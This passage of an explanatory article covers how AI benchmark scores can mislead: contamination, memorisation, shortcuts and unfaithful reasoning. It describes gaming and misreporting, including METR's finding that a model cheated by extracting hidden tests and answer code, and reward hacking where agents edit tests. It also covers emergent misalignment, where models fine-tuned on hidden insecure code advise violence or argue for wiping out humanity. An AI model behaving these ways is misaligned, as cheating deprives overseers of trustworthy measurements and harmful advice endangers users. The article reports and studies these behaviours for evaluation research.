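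All three models reproduced parts of some repairs or descriptions, but some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others. GPT-5.2 had received a hint that almost stated the repair. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment and several lines of code word for word, but these lines were in the project before the repair, which removed them. This shows that the model had learned the project's code, but is only weak evidence that it had learned the repair. The Gemini 3 Flash example is the clearest, because the model produced the description and the corrected code from the problem's identifier alone. OpenAI did not estimate what share of the 500 problems each model had seen. Reproducing a repair under persistent questioning also doesn't prove that a model used it when solving the problem.

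The audit also found faults in the tests. OpenAI took 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Most of the faulty problems had tests that required details the description left open, such as a particular function name, or checked for features it did not mention.

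Faulty tests and exposure to the original repairs make each other worse. A correct program can fail a test that requires an unstated function name, while a model that remembers the original repair will pass. Problems with faulty tests make up 82 of the 500, or 16.4%. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, a programmer who lacked it could score at most 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so any further gains could have come largely from exposure to the repairs.

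OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same search found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model reproduced a complete repair. OpenAI later audited that benchmark too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

### Fresh and altered questions

Researchers can write new test questions instead of searching for contamination. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had been public since 2021. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote a comparable set, GSM1k, and kept it private. Several families of models scored lower on the new problems, although the strongest models of the time showed little difference. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a high probability to the text of the GSM8K problems, which suggests that these models had memorised some of the problems.

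Later that year, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues created a test called GSM-Symbolic by turning GSM8K problems into templates, so that they could change the names and numbers while keeping the reasoning the same. Accuracy varied between versions of the same problem, and it fell much further when they added a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. The models in both studies are now old, but researchers can still use these tests to distinguish between explanations for a model's performance that they couldn't tell apart from a single score.

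A model may answer a question correctly because it has memorised the answer, uses a shortcut, or has a general method. The table shows the expected result when each explanation applies alone.

| Test | Memorised answer | Shortcut | General method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public question, unchanged | Right | Right | Right |
| New question from the same source | Guesses | Right | Right |
| Changed details and a different answer | Gives the old answer | Right if the clue still works | Right |
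| Necessary information removed | Gives the old answer | Still right if the clue remains | Guesses or declines to answer |
| Questions on the same skill without the clue | Guesses | Guesses | Right |

Testing a language model on new questions from the same source can reveal memorised answers but not shortcuts, because a shortcut that works on the old questions will usually work on the new ones too. Benchmarks that use a computer program to generate unlimited new questions have this limitation.

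### New questions with old patterns

CLADDER, released in 2023, generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, each with a description of which variables influence which and a list of probabilities. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used it to make 9,866 new questions. Current models that reason step by step before answering often scored above 90%. Since the questions were new, the models can't have memorised all the answers.

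Clarke and colleagues found that many questions could be answered with a simple shortcut. For example, a question might give the probability of recovery with and without a drug, then ask whether the drug increases the chance of recovery. In CLADDER, comparing these two probabilities nearly always gives the right answer, even when the question contains five others. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, averaged 87% using only superficial features of the text.

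The researchers then removed information from the questions. Without the background conditions and the description of which variables influence which, five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers removed some or all of the probabilities needed to work out the answer, accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above that.

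The result without the probabilities is stronger evidence than the result without the causal description. A person who understands causation might also compare the two probabilities if nobody mentioned any other influence, so a high score without the causal description doesn't prove that the model ignored the description when it was there. But nobody can calculate the answer without the probabilities, so the models must have used other clues, such as the wording or everyday knowledge about the variables.

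Deleting single tokens from a question changed GPT-5.2's accuracy erratically, which would not happen if it were using a general method. It answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but almost never after "hard" was deleted from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question about different variables, it was right only 8% of the time, and deleting any one of several unimportant tokens raised this to nearly 100%.

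Clarke and colleagues also tried CounterBench, an independent set of causal questions. The leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing and 29 to 44 points below their CLADDER scores. Their random forest scored 79.1% on the same questions, although it had learned only from superficial features of CLADDER. The two sets must therefore share some patterns, which the language models apparently did not use. The models' low scores fit the conclusion that they lacked a general method, but the random forest's result means that a high score on CounterBench would not have proved that they had one.

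It is less certain where the models learned the patterns. Four open models that had probably never seen CLADDER scored between 52.1% and 63.9%. After training on 16,000 CLADDER questions, all four scored above 94%. Clarke and colleagues infer that the leading models had also seen CLADDER data, which is plausible because copies are widely available online. But they had no access to those models' training data, and the leading models differ from the four open ones in many other ways.

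### Memorised answers alongside a method

Real models can combine the pure cases in the table. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add four-digit numbers and gave 5% of the training sums wrong answers. The networks first learned to add, giving correct answers even to the mislabelled sums. They later memorised the wrong answers while still adding new numbers almost perfectly.

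Du and colleagues then checked which answer each layer favoured. For sums with memorised wrong answers, the second layer still favoured the correct first digit about half the time, and the memorised digit only about a tenth of the time. By the next layer, the memorised digit had replaced the correct one. In a second task that needed two facts in sequence, erasing the intermediate result also made the network worse at recalling its memorised answers. The networks relied on a working method even to produce memorised answers, so evidence that a model has memorised a test question doesn't show that it couldn't have solved it.

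A model can also learn to use a memorised fact beyond its original wording. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, taught a small language model invented facts, each written as a name, a meaningless symbol and another name. They then trained it briefly on ordinary questions about half of the facts. Its accuracy across new wordings rose from 36% to 76%. A model that has stored a fact may therefore fail a reworded question because it has not learned to connect the new wording with the fact.

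In both studies, memorisation did little harm. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, found a case where more memorisation left the i.i.d. accuracy intact but slightly weakened the model elsewhere. They measured accuracy, which depends only on the final answer, and perplexity, which depends on how probable the model finds every token *y*ₜ of a reference solution:

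$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)$$

Here *x* is the question and *n* is the number of tokens in the solution. A perplexity of 4 means the model's average uncertainty per token equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

Ruan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to mathematics problems and compared it after three and ten passes through the data. Its perplexity on GSM8K solutions rose more than fourfold, so by that measure it had clearly overfitted, but its accuracy had not fallen.

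| Test | After 3 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| GSM8K with a neutral opening sentence | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average of six other mathematics tests | 60.2% | 58.1% |

The later version gave high probability to particular ways of writing a solution and little to other valid ones. This didn't matter on ordinary GSM8K questions, because the model could still reach the right number. The drops in performance on the other tests are small and come from a single pair of models, and the later version did better on one of the six tests. Still, they show why a developer who selects models only by final answers may miss a change that perplexity would reveal.

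### Reasoning steps that the answer does not depend on

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps don't prove that a model used a general method, because it can write correct steps and get its answer in another way. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that a hint about the answer could change a model's choice, and that the model then wrote reasoning to support that choice without mentioning the hint.

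Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, reproduced the choice between following and skipping a step in small networks. Each training example had the form

$$a \times b - c \;\rightarrow\; d - c \;\rightarrow\; o$$

where *d* is the product of *a* and *b*, and *o* is the final answer. All arithmetic is modulo 97, so each result is the remainder after division by 97. For example, 2 × 9 − 19 leads to 18 − 19 and then to 96.

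If every training example is correct, a network can predict *o* perfectly from either the written step or the original question. Ordinary test questions can't show which one it uses. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the written step and checked whether the answer changed with it. If they replace 18 with 50 in the example, a network that follows the step should answer 31 (50 − 19), while one that skips it should still answer 96.

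Networks trained on correct examples computed the answer from the written intermediate step, as intended, rather than directly from the question. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, since computing the answer takes one operation from the step and two from the question.

They then added errors to the training data. They replaced a number in the question with one probability and *d* in the written step with another, but always kept the original final answer. If 1% of questions and 10% of steps contain an error, a network that follows the written step will be right about 90% of the time, while one that works from the question will be right about 99% of the time. The network must therefore ignore the step it has just written to get the best i.i.d. score.

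Networks trained on this mixture first learned to follow the step. Later, when the question and the step disagreed, they spread their predictions over all possible answers. With still more training, they answered from the question and ignored the step. When Wang and colleagues made the question harder to solve directly, the steps had to contain more errors before the networks began to skip them. Longer training thus improved the score but made the written reasoning a worse guide to how the network got its answer.

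A further experiment is less convincing. Wang and colleagues used questions that end with multiplication by *c*, and treated certain values of *c*, including zero, as a shortcut to the answer 0. They report that changing the written step altered the answer more often on these questions. They interpret this as more skipping, but by their own definition it indicates less. The measure also can't work when *c* is zero, because the answer is then 0 whatever the step contains, even if the network follows the step faithfully.

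The main result covers networks with three layers and one intermediate step. Wang and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning, which developers now commonly use to train models that reason at length.

### Goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and training makes those that earn more reward more likely. Developers use it to train agents, which are systems that take a series of actions, such as moving through a game or editing and running code. An agent can learn an unintended solution in two different ways.

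The standard example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents that received a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward throughout training.

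In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The reward in CoinRun was correct, and it would have given the agent a low score on the new levels.

Reward hacking means getting a high reward or score by exploiting a flaw in how developers measure success. For example, a programming agent might change the tests instead of fixing the program.

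| Failure | Score in training | Task done in training | Score in the new setting | Task done in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun | High | Yes | Low | No |
| Reward hacking with the same faulty scoring | High | No | High | No |

An i.i.d. test doesn't detect goal misgeneralisation or reward hacking, because new CoinRun levels from the training distribution still have the coin at the end and new programming tasks still have the faulty scoring. Varying the coin's position during training can correct the agent's goal in CoinRun, but adding more programming tasks won't prevent reward hacking if the agent can cheat on those as well. Developers have to change the scoring or inspect how the agent got its result.

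### Three estimates for one model

Cheating can make a score almost meaningless, as METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model submitted intermediate answers containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

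| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three estimates robust. They differ so much because the time horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model solves 8 of 20 long tasks properly, fails 6 and cheats on 6. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluators discard those tasks, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first rate is below 50%, so the other two methods lead to a longer estimated horizon.

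None of these ways of handling cheating shows whether the model could have done the tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, and discarding those attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR used the general trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors. METR also notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

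OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that this requirement did not change its conclusions, but warns that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Reward hacking can spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it. In a related 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. When they then asked the model about other subjects, some of its replies advised users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, or argued for wiping out humanity. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways the model's makers did not intend. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

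The researchers did not find the same broad change in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching a security class. The change therefore depended on the context in which the assistant wrote the insecure code, as well as on the code itself.

Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2025 that produced it by training models on bad advice. It also cites others that produced it through reward hacking, both on harmless tasks and in the reinforcement learning that companies use for their products. The paper points out that many studies rely on very few questions and could mistake a general loss of ability for misalignment.

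Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets that can make a model broadly misaligned. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with harmless answers. They used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. For each dataset, they removed test items on its subject, so that a model trained on insecure code could not score as broadly misaligned by writing malware.

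If *r* is the rate of a bad behaviour before training and *r*′ the rate afterwards, their measure of change is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A Δ of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model always shows the behaviour after training. For example, a rise from 50% to 71% gives a Δ of 0.42. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets. Ability is the average score on three ordinary benchmarks, and coherence is the share of answers that made sense.

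| Model | Average Δ | Δ for deception | Change in ability | Change in coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 points | −23.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 points | −11.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 points | −26.5 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 points | −14.2 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 points | −16.7 points |
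| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 points | −12.9 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 points | −0.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 points | −0.1 points |

The control models showed almost no change, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in general can explain the effect. Loss of ability may explain part of the effect for Ministral, but little of it for Llama or Gemma-3-12B. Incoherent answers are a greater concern, because the researchers scored behaviour only on coherent ones. After training, some models gave fewer coherent answers, and those may be unrepresentative.

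Insecure code had a much weaker effect here than in GPT-4o. The average rate of misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions was 0.00 across the eight models, although discrimination still increased on the broader test (Δ = 0.18). The effect is therefore far from universal, but the models and training settings were different, so this does not refute the original result. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed on any dataset. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method, which adjusts a small set of added weights, may have missed important parts of that model's unusual architecture. They also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between seeds.

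### Why the effects spread

Memorisation can't explain why a model trained on flawed code changes its answers about money or human extinction. If the model had memorised only its training examples, it would behave differently only when given those coding requests or close copies of them. Emergent misalignment is generalisation in an unintended direction, as when the star-and-moon network used location for new images.

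Thousands of training examples with hidden security flaws fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "harm the user". Testing a model on new coding requests from the same source would not show which rule it had learned. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that Soligo and others found broad misalignment easier to induce than misalignment limited to the training task. If so, the inductive bias of fine-tuning favours the broad rule.

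Researchers disagree about where that preference comes from. One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including harmful ones, and that narrow training strengthens a harmful one. Studies that change a model's behaviour by adjusting a few directions in its internal activations support this view. But Miles Wang and colleagues found that different datasets lead to different kinds of misalignment. Models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tended to give directly harmful recommendations. Domingues and colleagues also found that models with identical scores on Betley's questions often differed considerably in at least one behaviour. These results fit a single harmful character only if it can take several forms.

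Betley and colleagues' classroom experiment supports an explanation based on apparent intent. Hidden flaws suggest an assistant that wants to deceive the user, but the same flaws provided for a security class suggest one that is helping. This is compatible with the explanation that training strengthens a particular character, because apparent intent could determine which character it strengthens.

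*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* examines the training data, comparing the model's internal representations of different texts to find out whether the spread of misalignment is surprising given what the base model has already learned. If the model already represents flawed code and harmful advice as similar, training on one could be expected to affect the other.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found signs that broad misalignment depends partly on the original model. They could use the model's activations on test questions before the narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. They then varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well with less broad misalignment, but found no strong examples. This result resembles the shortcuts that models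 learn with every random seed, although other training methods might reach a narrower solution.

Domingues and colleagues point out that the competing explanations rest on different models, datasets and training methods, so the results can't be used to choose between them. They also cite work by Jan Dubiński and others in which models treated for misalignment passed the standard tests but became misaligned again when a prompt contained certain contextual cues.
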